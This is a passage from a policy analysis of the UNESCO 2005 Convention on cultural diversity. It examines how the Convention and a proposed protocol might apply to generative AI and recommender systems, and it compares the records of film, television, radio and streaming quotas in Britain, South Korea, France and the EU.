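Much of this difficulty does not arise with writing assistants. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, people wrote the essays and AI suggestions made them more alike. The essays are cultural expressions on either reading, at least where they have cultural content, as an account of Diwali surely does. A rule about an assistant's default suggestions would thus directly address the diversity that the Convention protects. This is probably the best textual argument for regulating how a generative model behaves rather than where its output may appear, although the effects in the experiment were small.

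### What a state may do

In Article 5, the parties "reaffirm" their sovereign right to adopt cultural policies, which implies that they already had it. Article 6 gives eight examples of measures a state may take within its territory, ranging from regulation and public funding to support for artists, public institutions and media diversity. The list is open-ended, so a measure does not have to appear on it. The table matches four hypothetical AI rules with the closest examples.

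| Imaginary rule | Closest example in Article 6 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A streaming service must recommend some local films | Opportunities for domestic cultural goods and services | Few in the Convention itself |
| A public fund pays for recordings in a small language, which developers may use for training | Public financial assistance | The resulting model may not produce cultural expressions |
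| Generated songs do not count towards a radio quota | Support for artists | Someone must decide how much AI makes a song "generated" |
| A chatbot must vary the stories it writes | Regulation to protect and promote diversity | The stories may not be cultural expressions |

Another example in Article 6 is that a state may help independent domestic producers get effective access to the means of production and distribution. In 2005 that might have meant studios and cinema screens. A government could now try to stretch the provision to cover a place in a recommender system's results, or perhaps the computing power a small film company needs to run its own models.

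All such measures are subject to Article 2(1), under which nobody may invoke the Convention to infringe human rights. A government could not cite cultural diversity to justify blocking a chatbot that criticized it. The same paragraph makes people's ability to choose cultural expressions a condition of protecting diversity. This condition could count against a rule that pushed unwanted local films at viewers, and could support one that let users turn off a recommender system and browse the whole catalogue. The Convention adds no free-expression test of its own, so how far stronger measures could go depends on human-rights treaties and national constitutions.

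Under Article 8, a state may determine for itself that cultural expressions on its territory face extinction or another serious threat, and may then take "all appropriate measures" to preserve them. A country might do this for a language with a few thousand speakers if machine-written text began to crowd out human writing in it. The article sets no standard of proof, so a state might be able to act even though researchers have not yet measured how many local works AI displaces.

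Article 8 adds less power than its wording suggests, because Article 6 already permits regulation in ordinary times and emergency measures must still comply with the rest of the Convention. Article 8 mainly adds procedure. The state must report its measures to the treaty's Intergovernmental Committee, which may make recommendations, and under Article 17 the other parties must cooperate in providing assistance, particularly to developing countries.

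### What nobody can demand

The Convention permits governments to do much more than it requires of them. Under Article 7, parties "shall endeavour" to create an environment that encourages people to make and distribute their own cultural expressions, and to have access to diverse expressions from their own country and the rest of the world. This aim is broader than that of most quotas. A state could cite Article 7 when a recommender system shows everyone the same few domestic stars, even if foreign works are not displacing domestic ones. But the article only requires parties to try, so a government that had a modest arts budget and left AI alone could plausibly claim to have complied.

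Articles 9 and 16 impose firmer duties. Article 16 requires developed countries to give preferential treatment to artists and cultural goods from developing countries, but UNESCO reports that states have done so only to a very limited extent. Article 9 requires parties to report to UNESCO every four years. Between 2021 and 2024, 121 of the 158 parties (77 per cent) submitted a report, although some of the others may have joined too recently for one to be due.

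Weak enforcement helps to explain this record. When two parties disagree about what the Convention means, Article 25 requires them to negotiate. They may then jointly ask a third party to mediate. If that fails, either of them can start conciliation, in which a commission proposes a solution that both must consider in good faith but neither has to accept. A state can also opt out of conciliation when it joins.

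Only states and the few other bodies that can join the treaty may use this procedure. A singer in Dakar whose songs never appear in a streaming service's recommendations cannot bring a claim under it against the company, or against the Senegalese government for failing to act. The company cannot breach the Convention, which places no duties on companies. Senegal would first have to pass a law, and the singer's rights would come from that law.

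The Convention therefore provides a basis for regulating AI in the sense that it affirms that a state may act and gives it an internationally agreed reason for doing so. It does not supply a rule that a citizen, regulator or judge could apply directly to a recommender system, though lawyers defending a national law might cite the treaty to show that the law has a legitimate purpose. Its force against other states is also limited, because Article 20 leaves their rights and obligations under other treaties, including trade agreements, unchanged.

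### Who is outside

In January 2025, UNESCO counted 158 parties to the Convention, comprising 157 states and the European Union. The most important country that has not joined is the United States, which voted against the Convention in 2005. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several of the largest streaming services are based there.

The United States has not ratified the Convention, but a party can still regulate American companies that do business on its territory, as European countries already do with streaming services. US ratification would not bind Google itself in any case. A party would find it much harder to influence choices that a company makes abroad before a product arrives, such as which books go into a model's training data. The Convention offers little help there because it refers to measures for diversity within a party's own territory.

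The absence of the United States from the Convention has more effect on relations between governments. The United States has not accepted the premise that cultural goods deserve different treatment from other goods, and parties cannot take it to conciliation under the Convention. If it objects to a French or Canadian rule on AI, the Convention does not oblige it to consider the rule's cultural purpose.

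China, by contrast, is a party, but its membership creates no duties for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. In the tests described earlier, DeepSeek's model produced answers much like those of its American competitor, so a developer's home country is a poor guide to whether its products will serve the treaty's aims.

### What the parties did about the digital environment

The parties have agreed that the Convention applies online. In June 2017, after a four-year process, their conference approved Operational Guidelines for the digital environment by acclamation. The guidelines are not binding, but under general treaty law, interpreters take into account the parties' later agreement on how to apply a treaty. The guidelines therefore strengthen the view that the Convention is technologically neutral, at least for the distribution of culture.

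The guidelines were less effective as instructions. According to UNESCO's *Roadmap for the implementation of the guidelines* (2019), the treaty's committee saw within months that parties needed a clearer idea of what to do, and requested a plan. The resulting roadmap offered 20 sample activities that a government could carry out in two or three years. One combined fair pay for creators, greater transparency in the use of algorithms, and rules to help people discover local works. Each government could choose the activities that suited its needs and budget. It was supposed to start by studying its cultural industries and consulting the people in them, and to write or revise regulations only at the end.

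UNESCO was already considering AI four years before the release of ChatGPT. Before the committee discussed the plan in December 2018, UNESCO held a debate on AI as a working environment for artists, where speakers raised the uncertain copyright status of works made with AI.

Since then, the share of parties reporting measures to improve access to domestic culture online, or its discoverability, has risen from 60 per cent in 2017–2020 to 80 per cent in 2021–2024, according to UNESCO. These figures come from the governments' own reports and do not show that the guidelines caused the rise. The measures also vary widely. Latvia's national library put 3.8 million books, films and other items online. In Uganda, a telephone company and a film-industry consortium launched a streaming service for local films in 2021, but the company no longer appears to support it. Projects like these make more works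 available but do not change how large commercial platforms rank their catalogues.

Culture ministries often lack the authority to do that themselves, and they seldom work with the ministries that have it. UNESCO found that only 214 of the 3,908 measures reported by parties and civil society groups came from cooperation between ministries. Communications ministries took part in 5.1 per cent of those 214, or about 11 measures worldwide.

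ThePrint's *UNESCO cites India's regional OTT content push as example for others* (2026) reports that in 2025 the conference of parties found existing regulatory frameworks "inadequate" to deal with generative AI. The Convention may still apply, because a treaty can authorize regulation that no country has yet written. The parties are now revising the guidelines to cover generative AI.

### One AI law in 148

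UNESCO's director-general cites the count of AI laws mentioned earlier as a sign of this gap, saying that only one of the 148 laws "places culture at its core". According to ThePrint, the count covers 128 countries from 2016 to 2023. These numbers match the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI research institute, so UNESCO almost certainly took the count from there.

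The Stanford team searched the 128 countries' legislation for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 148 laws, from only 32 of the countries. It then assigned each law one main subject from a list that the US Congress uses to classify its own legislation. Only one law, passed in 2022, fell into the category that combines arts, culture and religion. It is unclear from the category alone whether that law is about culture or religion, or how much of it concerns AI, so "culture at its core" is a generous description.

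The denominator of 148 is also too large. Stanford HAI assigned subjects only to laws in which AI played a substantial part. The figures in its chart add up to 99 laws, so the proportion is closer to one in 100. The largest group, with 31 laws, is economics and public finance, because budget laws often include money for AI.

One in 99 is still very few, but the method would miss much of the law that matters here. It would omit a broadcasting act that regulated recommender systems without using the words "artificial intelligence", and it would list a broad AI law with a chapter on culture under another subject. The count also excludes rules issued by government agencies, so it probably leaves out China's 2023 generative AI measures, which require developers to take steps to improve the diversity of their training data. Those measures come closer than most AI laws to a rule against homogenization,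 although the diversity they require need not be cultural.

The figures also end in 2023, before the European Union enacted its AI Act, and later figures are not directly comparable. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the Stanford index now uses a different source and counts laws only in the G20, a group of large economies. If a country outside the G20 passed a law on AI and its national language in 2025, that law would not be counted.

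## What would a UNESCO protocol on the digital environment add?

No such protocol exists yet. If the parties to the 2005 Convention agreed on one, it would be a separate treaty attached to the Convention, with its own members. The Convention mostly permits governments to act, but a protocol could require all its members to do so, for instance by passing a law on how streaming services or chatbots recommend local works.

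### From an expert report to a recommendation

All parties to the Convention sit in its Conference of Parties, which meets every two years. An Intergovernmental Committee of 24 states meets annually and prepares the Conference's decisions. In June 2023, with support from Canada and Quebec, the Conference set up a Reflection Group of 18 independent experts on the digital environment. The group reported in December 2024 with 11 recommendations. The first was a protocol to "complement, strengthen and enhance" the Convention, particularly in view of AI. The other ten dealt with less contentious work, such as sharing good practices and training officials.

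In February 2025 the Committee adopted those ten and left out the protocol, according to the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), a network of about thirty organizations that represent artists, independent producers and publishers. The Conference took up the question that June, with seven legal options before it. In Resolution 10.CP 8.b it asked UNESCO's staff to keep studying a protocol and the alternatives and to report back in February 2026. It also decided to update the Operational Guidelines to cover generative AI. The French Coalition for Cultural Diversity's *UNESCO COP 2025 review* describes the outcome as a "common will to develop an additional protocol", which overstates a request for further study.

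The Committee went further in February 2026, when, according to IFCCD, its members agreed to recommend that the Conference adopt a protocol. The federation's Canadian member, CDCE (2026), speaks of "near-unanimous support". Another supporter, European Coalitions for Cultural Diversity, describes the decision more cautiously in *New ambition for cultural diversity and AI at UNESCO* (2026), saying that states backed the "development" of a protocol. That is probably the better description, since there is no text yet for the Conference to adopt. UNESCO's own *Nineteenth session of the Intergovernmental Committee* (2026) mentions only that the Committee reviewed a study of the legal options.

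The Conference next meets in 2027. An early scenario had it adopting a protocol then, but by June 2025 UNESCO's staff had moved adoption to 2029, which disappointed the CDCE (*10th Session of the Conference of Parties to the Convention*, 2025). If the 2027 meeting only authorizes drafting, 2029 is the next regular chance to approve the protocol, and ratification would start after that. Negotiations had apparently not begun by 24 July 2026, when the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly tabled a draft resolution urging France to get the European Union to open them. The revised guidelines should come sooner. The Committee allowed more time for them, but UNESCO held a public consultation, and work on the text was due to resume in autumn 2026.

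### What each option would do

IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) lists the seven options and classifies the first four as non-binding and the last three as binding.

| Option | Who would adopt it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Operational Guidelines | Conference of Parties | Guide how parties read and apply the Convention |
| General declaration | Conference of Parties | States a shared political position |
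| Action plan | Conference of Parties | Sets tasks and priorities |
| Recommendation | UNESCO's General Conference | Advises all UNESCO members, including those outside the Convention |
| Amendment | Conference of Parties | Changes the Convention for parties that ratify the change |
| Interpretative declaration | Conference of Parties | Settles what existing articles mean |
| Additional protocol | Conference of Parties | Creates new duties for states that ratify it |

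An interpretative declaration is the weakest of the three binding options. The parties could use it to declare that "distribution" includes a chatbot's film suggestions, but not to turn duties to pursue a result into duties to achieve one, which the Convention mostly lacks.

An amendment could do that, but slowly. Under the Convention's rules, it would take effect only after two-thirds of the parties had ratified it, or about 108 of the 161 members that IFCCD counted in early 2026. Even then, it would bind only those that had ratified it. The drafters of a protocol can choose a lower threshold. The Convention needed 30 ratifications to take effect, and a protocol with the same rule could start with a fairly small group of states.

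A protocol binds only the states that ratify it because states take on treaty duties by consent. A delegate's vote in Paris approves the wording, but the duties begin only once the government has ratified, usually after its parliament has agreed, and enough other states have ratified too. If Senegal ratified and China did not, only Senegal would have to pass the required laws.

A protocol would still bind companies only indirectly. The one envisaged in the draft resolution in Morin-Desailly (2026), *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à encourager l’élaboration d’un protocole additionnel*, would spell out the responsibilities of digital platforms as well as the obligations of states. A treaty between states would normally do this by requiring each member to impose those responsibilities in national law, and a government that failed to pass such a law would be in clearer breach than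 it is today. The effect would depend on enforcement. If the protocol relied only on the Convention's conciliation procedure, the government could reject the outcome.

### What supporters want in it

The IFCCD wants a protocol to cover generative AI, discoverability, linguistic diversity and platform transparency. Morin-Desailly's list is similar but adds fair pay for creators, support for independent production, and a guarantee that cultural policies can apply fully online.

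The draft revision of the guidelines, which IFCCD's *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention* (2026) goes through clause by clause, gives a better idea of what detailed rules might look like. One clause would have states support the discoverability of national and local works on platforms that use recommendation algorithms and on "conversational tools". For example, if someone in Lisbon asked a chatbot for three films, Portugal would have a reason to care whether any were Portuguese. Another clause concerns transparency about the works AI systems use, the algorithms that recommend and moderate content, and the criteria for sharing revenue. A third would support large language models in more languages, with good datasets for minority and Indigenous languages.

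Few of these subjects are new to UNESCO. Its member states unanimously adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and its articles on culture (94 to 100) cover the effect of algorithms on languages, the training of artists, economic concentration, the discoverability of local content, and intellectual property. States report periodically on what they have done, but the Recommendation does not bind them. IFCCD also considers its tone too favourable to AI, for example in article 96, which advises states to train artists to judge which AI tools suit their work and to help design them. A protocol would therefore differ from the Recommendation mainly in its legal force, and perhaps in being warier of AI.

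Neither list of demands includes a duty to make generated text or music more varied. A rule on discoverability would affect which existing works a chatbot recommends, but not the stories it writes or the phrases it suggests to someone describing Diwali. The draft guidelines come closest, with a clause that encourages training data representative of diverse cultural expressions. This could help with gaps in a model's knowledge. But the tests on climate answers suggest that much of the narrowing happens in post-training, and if so, better pretraining data may not prevent it.

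### A "right to use AI"

The most disputed part of the draft is Principle 1.2, under which parties would recognize creators' right to use AI "in the name of artistic freedom". Parties would preserve the status of artists who use AI, affirm that a work keeps its cultural status even if a tool assisted its creator, and make AI tools easier for creators to obtain.

Guillaume Prieur, the president of IFCCD, told the Committee in February 2026 that such a right was "an absolute contradiction" in a text meant to protect artists. Prieur (2026) argued in *Proposed revisions to the Operational Guidelines to the implementation of the Convention* that it could let people claim authors' rights over largely AI-generated products. IFCCD adds that international law contains no such right and that artists need a right to refuse AI instead. Artists may find it hard to refuse in practice, since a studio that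 wants cheaper scripts could present AI as the normal way of working. In its *UNESCO Submission on the Proposed Amendments to the Operational Guidelines* (2026), the International Authors Forum warns of this kind of pressure on artists whose working conditions are already fragile. The Forum asks UNESCO to delete the principle, though it welcomes the draft as a whole and accepts that AI can be a useful tool for authors.

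The principle is worded more narrowly than its critics suggest. It covers tools that assist the creator of a cultural expression, and another part of the draft separates human work from content that AI generates on its own. Together, these provisions would partly answer the question of who counts as a creator when AI is involved, which the Convention leaves open. A songwriter who rewrites a model's attempt at a verse would still count as one, but a company that uploads thousands of generated songs without listening to them would not.

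IFCCD argues that UNESCO should not define "purely" generated content or "substantial human involvement", but it also wants states to reserve public support for works that result from a human creative process. A film fund that followed this advice would soon have to decide for itself whether a film with an AI-generated crowd scene qualifies. The critics have a better case against the clause on access to AI tools. Artists can remain free to use a tool without government help in getting it, so UNESCO could drop that clause and keep the protection for assisted works.

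### How much of this is about diversity?

In 2025 IFCCD proposed seven principles for the revised guidelines. Two directly concern money (fair remuneration and better economic conditions for creators and local cultural businesses), and two directly concern diversity (protecting diverse expressions and measuring the effects of recommendations). The other three, on transparency about AI data, the uniqueness of human creativity and equitable access, could serve either aim.

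Once there was a draft, the balance shifted toward creators' rights. In April 2026 seven international bodies, including IFCCD and CISAC (the confederation of authors' societies), made four demands in IFCCD's *Joint Advocacy for Operational Guidelines under the 2005 Convention* (2026). They wanted AI developers to obtain permission for protected works, pay for them and disclose their use. They also wanted UNESCO to delete the right to use AI from the draft, withdraw its support for developing large language models, and remove a clause on AI translation and dubbing. Only the demand about language models deals directly with homogenization. Separately, IFCCD asked UNESCO to place the section on inclusion, which contains the clauses on languages and discoverability, after those on creators' rights and transparency.

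Income affects diversity because musicians who can't earn a living record fewer songs, and those who sing in small languages often have little income to lose. IFCCD cites a CISAC forecast that generative AI will put 24 per cent of music creators' income and 21 per cent of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028. Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *Kurzinformation zum UNESCO-Weltkulturbericht 2026* (2026), a briefing for the German parliament, attributes a forecast with the same percentages to UNESCO. CISAC's members collect royalties, so it has an interest in the result. An average loss also does not show whether a national star or a little-known folk singer would bear it.

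Yet payment alone would not make AI output less uniform. A developer could license every book in its training data and still produce a model that usually compares time to a river. The two aims can also conflict. The draft guidelines encourage the inclusion of works from developing countries in training data. IFCCD opposes this clause because it thinks the clause implies an exception to copyright, and it wants language projects to have the consent of the communities concerned. Requiring consent would protect a community's stories, but it would also add costs that a developer might avoid by leaving the language out. IFCCD also objects that a few large companies control the models, which fits the evidence that a model can work in Arabic and still lean towards Western content.

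The clause on AI dubbing and subtitling poses a similar problem. The seven bodies fear it would help to replace professional translators, who also protect cultural nuance. They are probably right where a distributor would otherwise have hired a translator. But the makers of a low-budget film in a small language may be unable to pay for subtitles in ten other languages, and machine translation could bring the film an audience without taking anyone's job. A clause limited to works that would otherwise go untranslated might serve both aims, though it would be hard to enforce.

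### Doubts about a protocol

Most public accounts of these meetings come from the protocol's supporters, and they do not name a state that objected. There was evidently some hesitation, because the Committee declined to endorse the idea in 2025 and its support a year later was only "near-unanimous". The Committee's 24 member states are also a small part of the membership, and a vote to begin work does not commit any state to ratify the result.

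The United States is the most likely opponent, although it is not a party to the convention and could not block adoption by a vote. Morin-Desailly recalls that in the original negotiations it resisted applying cultural diversity quickly and concretely, rather than the principle itself. CDCE cites a more recent sign of opposition, a February 2025 American memorandum aimed at foreign laws that affect online platforms. Governments that expect American retaliation may support a protocol at UNESCO and then delay ratifying it.

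Supporters of a protocol also have doubts. IFCCD acknowledges that a protocol would take resources from faster measures, needs broad membership to be worthwhile, and must not encroach on the work of WIPO or the UN's telecommunications agency. Its emphasis on copyright makes this last condition difficult to meet. IFCCD also quotes Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN special rapporteur on cultural rights, to show how urgent the matter is. But her warning that there is no time for "lengthy and complex reforms" also applies to a treaty that may not open for ratification until 2029. To address the delay, CDCE asked for a general declaration in the meantime.

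Pursuing a protocol also carries a legal risk. If supporters argue that states need one before they can protect culture from AI, a company challenging a national law could cite that argument as evidence that the Convention does not already cover such laws. The drafters could reduce this risk by stating that the protocol adds duties and leaves states' existing powers intact.

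## Have quotas for films, television and radio worked?

Several of the rules that supporters want in a protocol already exist in national law, and quotas are the oldest of them. Quotas are more common in developed countries than in developing ones. UNESCO reports that 24 per cent of countries have them for subscription video on demand, including 62 per cent of developed countries and 5 per cent of developing ones. For free-to-air television the figures were 76 and 33 per cent, for pay television 68 and 20 per cent, and for radio 36 and 24 per cent. UNESCO suggests that many developing countries still concentrate on traditional broadcasters and lack the means to regulate foreign platforms. However, the survey counts laws and does not test whether they changed what people watch or hear.

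### What a quota has to specify

A quota has to specify who must comply, what counts toward it, how to measure the share and what happens to firms that fall short. The four best-known quotas differ on these points.

| Quota | Who must comply | What counts | Measure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1927 | Film distributors and cinemas | Films by British companies with mainly British staff | Share of footage over a year | Fines, then possible loss of licence |
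| South Korea | Cinemas | Korean films | Days a year on each screen | Temporary closure |
| French radio | Private stations | Songs in French or a regional language | Share of plays at main listening hours, checked monthly | Formal warning, then fines or other sanctions |
| EU catalogues | On-demand video services | Works made mainly in Europe, including Britain | Share of titles in each national catalogue | Set by each member state |

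Firms tend to look for the cheapest work that meets the definition. The British Act counted films from anywhere in the Empire, so Columbia Pictures had some made in Victoria, British Columbia, for British cinemas. Definitions can also exclude works that most people would include. In 1991 Canada's radio rules did not treat Bryan Adams's new songs as Canadian, because he had written them with a foreign producer. French radio stations can count a Belgian singer's songs in French toward their quota, but not a French band's songs in English.

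Enforcement varies too. UNESCO reports that about two-thirds of the parties to the 2005 Convention have a regulator that monitors whether media meet their cultural and linguistic obligations. That proportion has hardly changed since the previous survey.

It is hard to know what would have happened without a quota. If cinemas would have given half their screen time to domestic films anyway, a 40 per cent quota changes nothing, and economists call it non-binding. If they would have given only 10 per cent, the quota is binding, but a later rise in domestic films may still be due to a new technology, a subsidy or a run of good scripts. Because governments do not choose at random which cinemas must comply, researchers have to compare years or countries that differ in many other ways.

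### Britain's quota quickies

The British Act set quotas of British films for distributors as well as cinemas. A company that distributed foreign films in Britain had to acquire British ones too. These had to make up 7.5 per cent of its footage at first, and by 1936 both quotas had risen to 20 per cent. Many of the big distributors were branches of Hollywood studios, which made their money from American films and had no reason to build up a competitor. They commissioned the cheapest British films they could get, often for about £1 per foot. An hour of film is 5,400 feet long, so a producer might have had little more than £5,000 to make it. Critics called these films "quota quickies", and some cinemas reportedly showed them in the morning while the cleaners were at work.

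The Act raised output. British studios made a few dozen features a year in the mid-1920s and around 200 a year in the mid-1930s. By then cinemas were showing more British film than the law required, which suggests the quota no longer constrained most cinemas, although it still constrained the American distributors. Sound film, which arrived soon after the Act, may also have helped by giving audiences a reason to prefer British voices.

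Even the quickies may have been useful. Michael Powell, who later co-directed *The Red Shoes*, learned his trade on them, and the film historian Steve Chibnall argues in *Quota Quickies* (2007) that many were better than their reputation. This is a reasonable defence of the quota as training for an industry, but a weaker defence of it as cultural policy, because the films were supposed to give British audiences an alternative to Hollywood that they would want to see.

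In 1938 Parliament required a feature to have labour costs of at least £7,500 to count towards the quota, and allowed more expensive films to count two or three times. Hollywood studios then made fewer but larger British productions, such as *Goodbye, Mr. Chips*. The number of British films fell by about half, though a collapse in film finance in 1937 was partly responsible.

In 1948 the government raised the quota for main features to 45 per cent, but British studios could not make enough films to fill it. Many cinemas obtained exemptions or missed the target, and by 1950 the government had cut the quota to 30 per cent.

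### South Korea's disputed success

South Korea has had a screen quota since 1966. From the mid-1980s each screen had to show Korean films on 146 days a year (40 per cent), although cinemas could apply for reductions. In July 2006 the government cut the requirement to 73 days, a concession that the United States had sought before trade talks. Film-makers protested for months, and the actor Choi Min-sik returned a state medal in protest.

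| Year | Quota | Korean films' approximate share of tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 146 days | 16% |
| 2005 | 146 days | 59% |
| 2006 | 146 days, then 73 from July | 64% |
| 2008 | 73 days | 42% |
| 2013 | 73 days | 60% |

Korean films' share of the audience rose from 16 to 59 per cent under the same quota, so the number of days in the law cannot explain the rise. Defenders of the quota reply that its enforcement changed. In 1993 film-makers began to check whether cinemas showed the Korean films they reported, which made cheating harder. On this account, cinemas had to show Korean films on more days in practice. An assured place on screen would also have made investors more willing to finance Korean films.

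Jimmyn Parc disagrees. In *The effects of protection in cultural industries* (2017), he argues that protection did little for Korean cinema and that competition and business investment did much more. For years, companies had earned the right to import foreign films by making Korean ones, which led to quota quickies in Korea too. Local firms depended on these import licences, but Hollywood companies broke up the system when they began distributing their own films in Korea in 1988. Large conglomerates then moved into production, the Constitutional Court ended prior censorship in 1996, and the first multiplex opened in 1998. These changes came so close together that national statistics cannot separate their effects from those of better enforcement.

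Events after 2006 partly support Parc. Korean films recovered from the drop to 42 per cent without a higher quota. The drop fits what film-makers had predicted, but the industry had also released an unusually large number of films around 2006, and many lost money. The recovery doesn't prove that the quota was useless. The government had softened the cut with a film fund of 400 billion won, half of it from a levy on cinema tickets, so one form of support partly replaced another.

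The quota was probably most useful in the 1990s, when Korean films attracted far less than 40 per cent of the audience and cinemas had a reason to avoid them. It is hard to see what the quota added once Korean films accounted for more than half of all ticket sales. It may still work as insurance against a bad decade, which is how many of its supporters now describe it.

Neither version of the quota specified which Korean films cinemas should show. *The Host*, a monster film, opened weeks after the cut on roughly a third of the country's screens and sold 13 million tickets. A day of showing it counted as much towards the quota as a day of showing a first-time director's film. Some Korean legislators have since proposed limiting the share of screens any one film can take, which would address balance directly.

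### French radio and the same ten songs

There is a stronger case that the French radio quota changed what people hear. Parliament passed it in 1994, and stations had until January 1996 to ensure that 40 per cent of the songs they played were in French. At least half of those had to come from new artists or be new releases. Skyrock, a station for young listeners, switched to rap in 1996, partly because the genre offered many new songs in French. Other stations had largely ignored rap. The quota seems to have helped bring it to a national audience, an effect on variety that counting French songs would not show.

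French productions rose from about half of music sales in the mid-1990s to about 60 per cent in the early 2000s. The quota probably contributed, because record companies had reason to sign more French-language singers once radio stations needed their songs. But French rap might have grown anyway, as rap did in countries without a quota.

*Pop Internationalism* (2013), by the economists Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel, used music charts from 22 countries, going back to 1960, to study how much music countries buy from one another. It found that listeners' preference for domestic music had grown, and concluded that radio quotas may explain part of the increase. This is more support for quotas than most studies of film quotas offer, but the effect is uncertain because countries that adopt quotas may already be more interested in their own music.

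Stations found they could comply easily by playing a few proven French hits over and over. The 2016 limit on heavy rotation, described earlier, leaves a station as concentrated as NRJ with two options. It can keep the same concentration and raise its French-language plays from 400 to about 526 in every 1,000. Or it can stay at 400 and give 96 of the top ten's plays to less familiar songs. The second option, which is the one legislators wanted, is probably less risky for a station worried about losing listeners to English-language hits elsewhere.

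The stations objected that record companies were not releasing enough suitable songs in French, and several stopped following the quota for a day in September 2015 in protest. Their complaint was self-interested but had some substance, because a station that changes its playlist can lose listeners quickly. The South African Broadcasting Corporation lost audiences and advertising after it told its radio stations in 2016 to play 90 per cent local music, and it abandoned the policy the following year. A quota controls what a station plays, but listeners can change the station or, more recently, open a streaming app that has no quota.

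### Europe's streaming catalogues

Article 13 of the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires European works to make up at least 30 per cent of on-demand services' catalogues, although UNESCO's survey describes this share as "recommended". Member states had until September 2020 to put the requirement into national law. Services with a small audience or turnover are exempt, and a state may set a higher quota, as France does with 60 per cent for services established there. A service generally follows the rules of the state where it has its European base, which for Netflix is the Netherlands. The European Commission must evaluate the directive by 19 December 2026 and may propose changes.

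On average, catalogues appear to meet the quota, though individual services may not. *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues* (Grece, 2025) reports that in June 2025 European works made up 32 per cent of subscription catalogues, 33 per cent of rental and purchase catalogues and 35 per cent of free ones. The data cover 25 EU countries and come from the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks the film and television market. The 32 per cent average is barely higher than the 31 per cent found in an earlier count, described in Digital TV News' *30% of EU SVOD viewing time*. Both counts came after the deadline for national laws, so neither can show how much the quota initially raised the share.

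European works made up 46 per cent of the 199,613 different films and television seasons on offer somewhere in the EU, but a smaller share of the catalogues available to subscribers in any one country. The average EU title appeared in about 8 catalogues, compared with about 19 for the average American title, based on Grece's totals. In Slovenia, EU works made up 11 per cent of catalogues, and the share of Slovenian works rounded to zero. In France, EU works made up 36 per cent, and two-thirds of those were French.

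A streaming catalogue in Slovenia could satisfy the directive without a single Slovenian film, because the definition of a European work covers the whole continent. It includes British series, which are in English and already have a large international audience. This suits a streaming service that wants to use the same titles everywhere, and it fits the directive's aim of a European market, but it does little for a small national culture.

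Viewing figures show a further gap. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025) covers Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries between January and September 2024. European works took 25 per cent of viewing time, and EU works alone took 16 per cent. The table compares these shares with Grece's catalogue figures.

| Origin of work | Share of subscription catalogues | Share of viewing time |
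|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own country | 5% | about 9% |
| Other EU countries | 17% | about 7% |
| Rest of Europe, mainly Britain | 10% | 9% |
| All European works | 32% | 25% |

The columns cover different services, countries and dates, so the exact gaps mean little. But when the Observatory compared comparable data, EU works still had a smaller share of viewing than of the catalogues in seven of the nine countries, and works from other EU countries accounted for most of the gap. Its earlier study, reported by Digital TV News, found that national works had a larger share of viewing than of the catalogues in seven of nine countries, while works from other EU countries had a smaller share in all nine.

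That earlier study put the European share of viewing at 30 per cent. The drop to 25 per cent probably reflects a change in the data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Key Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the share of EU works in viewing has been fairly stable since 2020.

The same report suggests that services add foreign European works to meet the quota and that these works struggle to find an audience. Suppose a service has 5,000 titles, of which 1,000 are European. It can reach 30 per cent by adding 715 European titles or by removing 1,667 non-European ones. An old documentary counts as much as a new drama season that cost tens of millions of euros, so the service has little reason to add dramas rather than cheaper works. Documentaries make up a larger share of Europe's catalogues than of its viewing time, though services may also stock them because they are cheap or because a few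 subscribers love them. Removing titles would be even cheaper, and would raise the European share while making the catalogue less varied.

Low viewing does not always mean that a quota has failed. The Observatory sees no reason why viewing should match the make-up of a catalogue, because some titles attract new subscribers and others keep existing ones. A Finn who watches two Portuguese films a year benefits from having them available, even though they hardly affect the national total. On this view the quota protects choice, but only for people who know what to look for, which is why the directive also requires services to display European works prominently.

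Newer figures also suggest a problem of balance. According to pressetext's *40 Prozent Originalinhalte bei Fernsehstaffeln*, the Observatory's latest study, published in November 2026, found that viewing of EU works is much more concentrated on a few titles than viewing of works from anywhere else. If a handful of Spanish or French hits account for most viewing of EU works, the other works that count towards the quota reach very few people.

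### Why television does better

European works have done better on traditional television. Since 1989, EU law has required channels to give them most of their airtime where practicable, not counting news, sport, games and advertising. Without those exclusions, a channel could have met the quota by showing football. Cineuropa's *Theatrical films and TV movies represent 13% of total TV viewing time* reports that EU films often drew a disproportionately large share of the audience for their number, based on 2023 data from 141 channels in 18 EU countries.

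Part of the explanation may be that a channel has limited airtime. If it must show a European film at nine in the evening, it loses money when nobody watches, so it has a reason to pick one that people will like. A streaming service can add a film to its catalogue without removing another, and it costs little to keep the film there even if nobody watches it. Broadcasters also rely more on national works, which viewers prefer. In free online catalogues, many of which belong to broadcasters, 78 per cent of EU television seasons come from the viewer's own country, compared with 30 per cent in subscription catalogues.

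Television channels can also meet their quota cheaply, because studio entertainment and reality shows can count as European works and cost much less to make than drama. Many channels would have shown plenty of domestic programmes without any law, so their high European share is little evidence of what the quota added.

### Quotas compared with subsidies

Quotas have worked best at increasing supply. When a quota is enforced and set above what firms would otherwise offer, they make or buy more domestic works, as they did in Britain. The effect in the EU is less clear. Global streaming services accounted for 24 per cent of spending on original European content in 2024, up from 8 per cent in 2020, and Screen Daily attributes part of this growth to incentives in the directive. But the directive also lets states require services to invest in production, so the catalogue quota cannot be credited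 with the whole effect. Lower production costs, tax breaks and the wish to attract local subscribers also contributed.

About 58 per cent of the streaming services' spending went to Britain and Spain. Britain is no longer bound by the directive, although its works still count towards the quota. Most EU countries gained little and continued to depend on their public broadcasters. The growth may also be ending. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Original European content spending reaches EUR 24.7 billion in 2025* describes a sharp slowdown.

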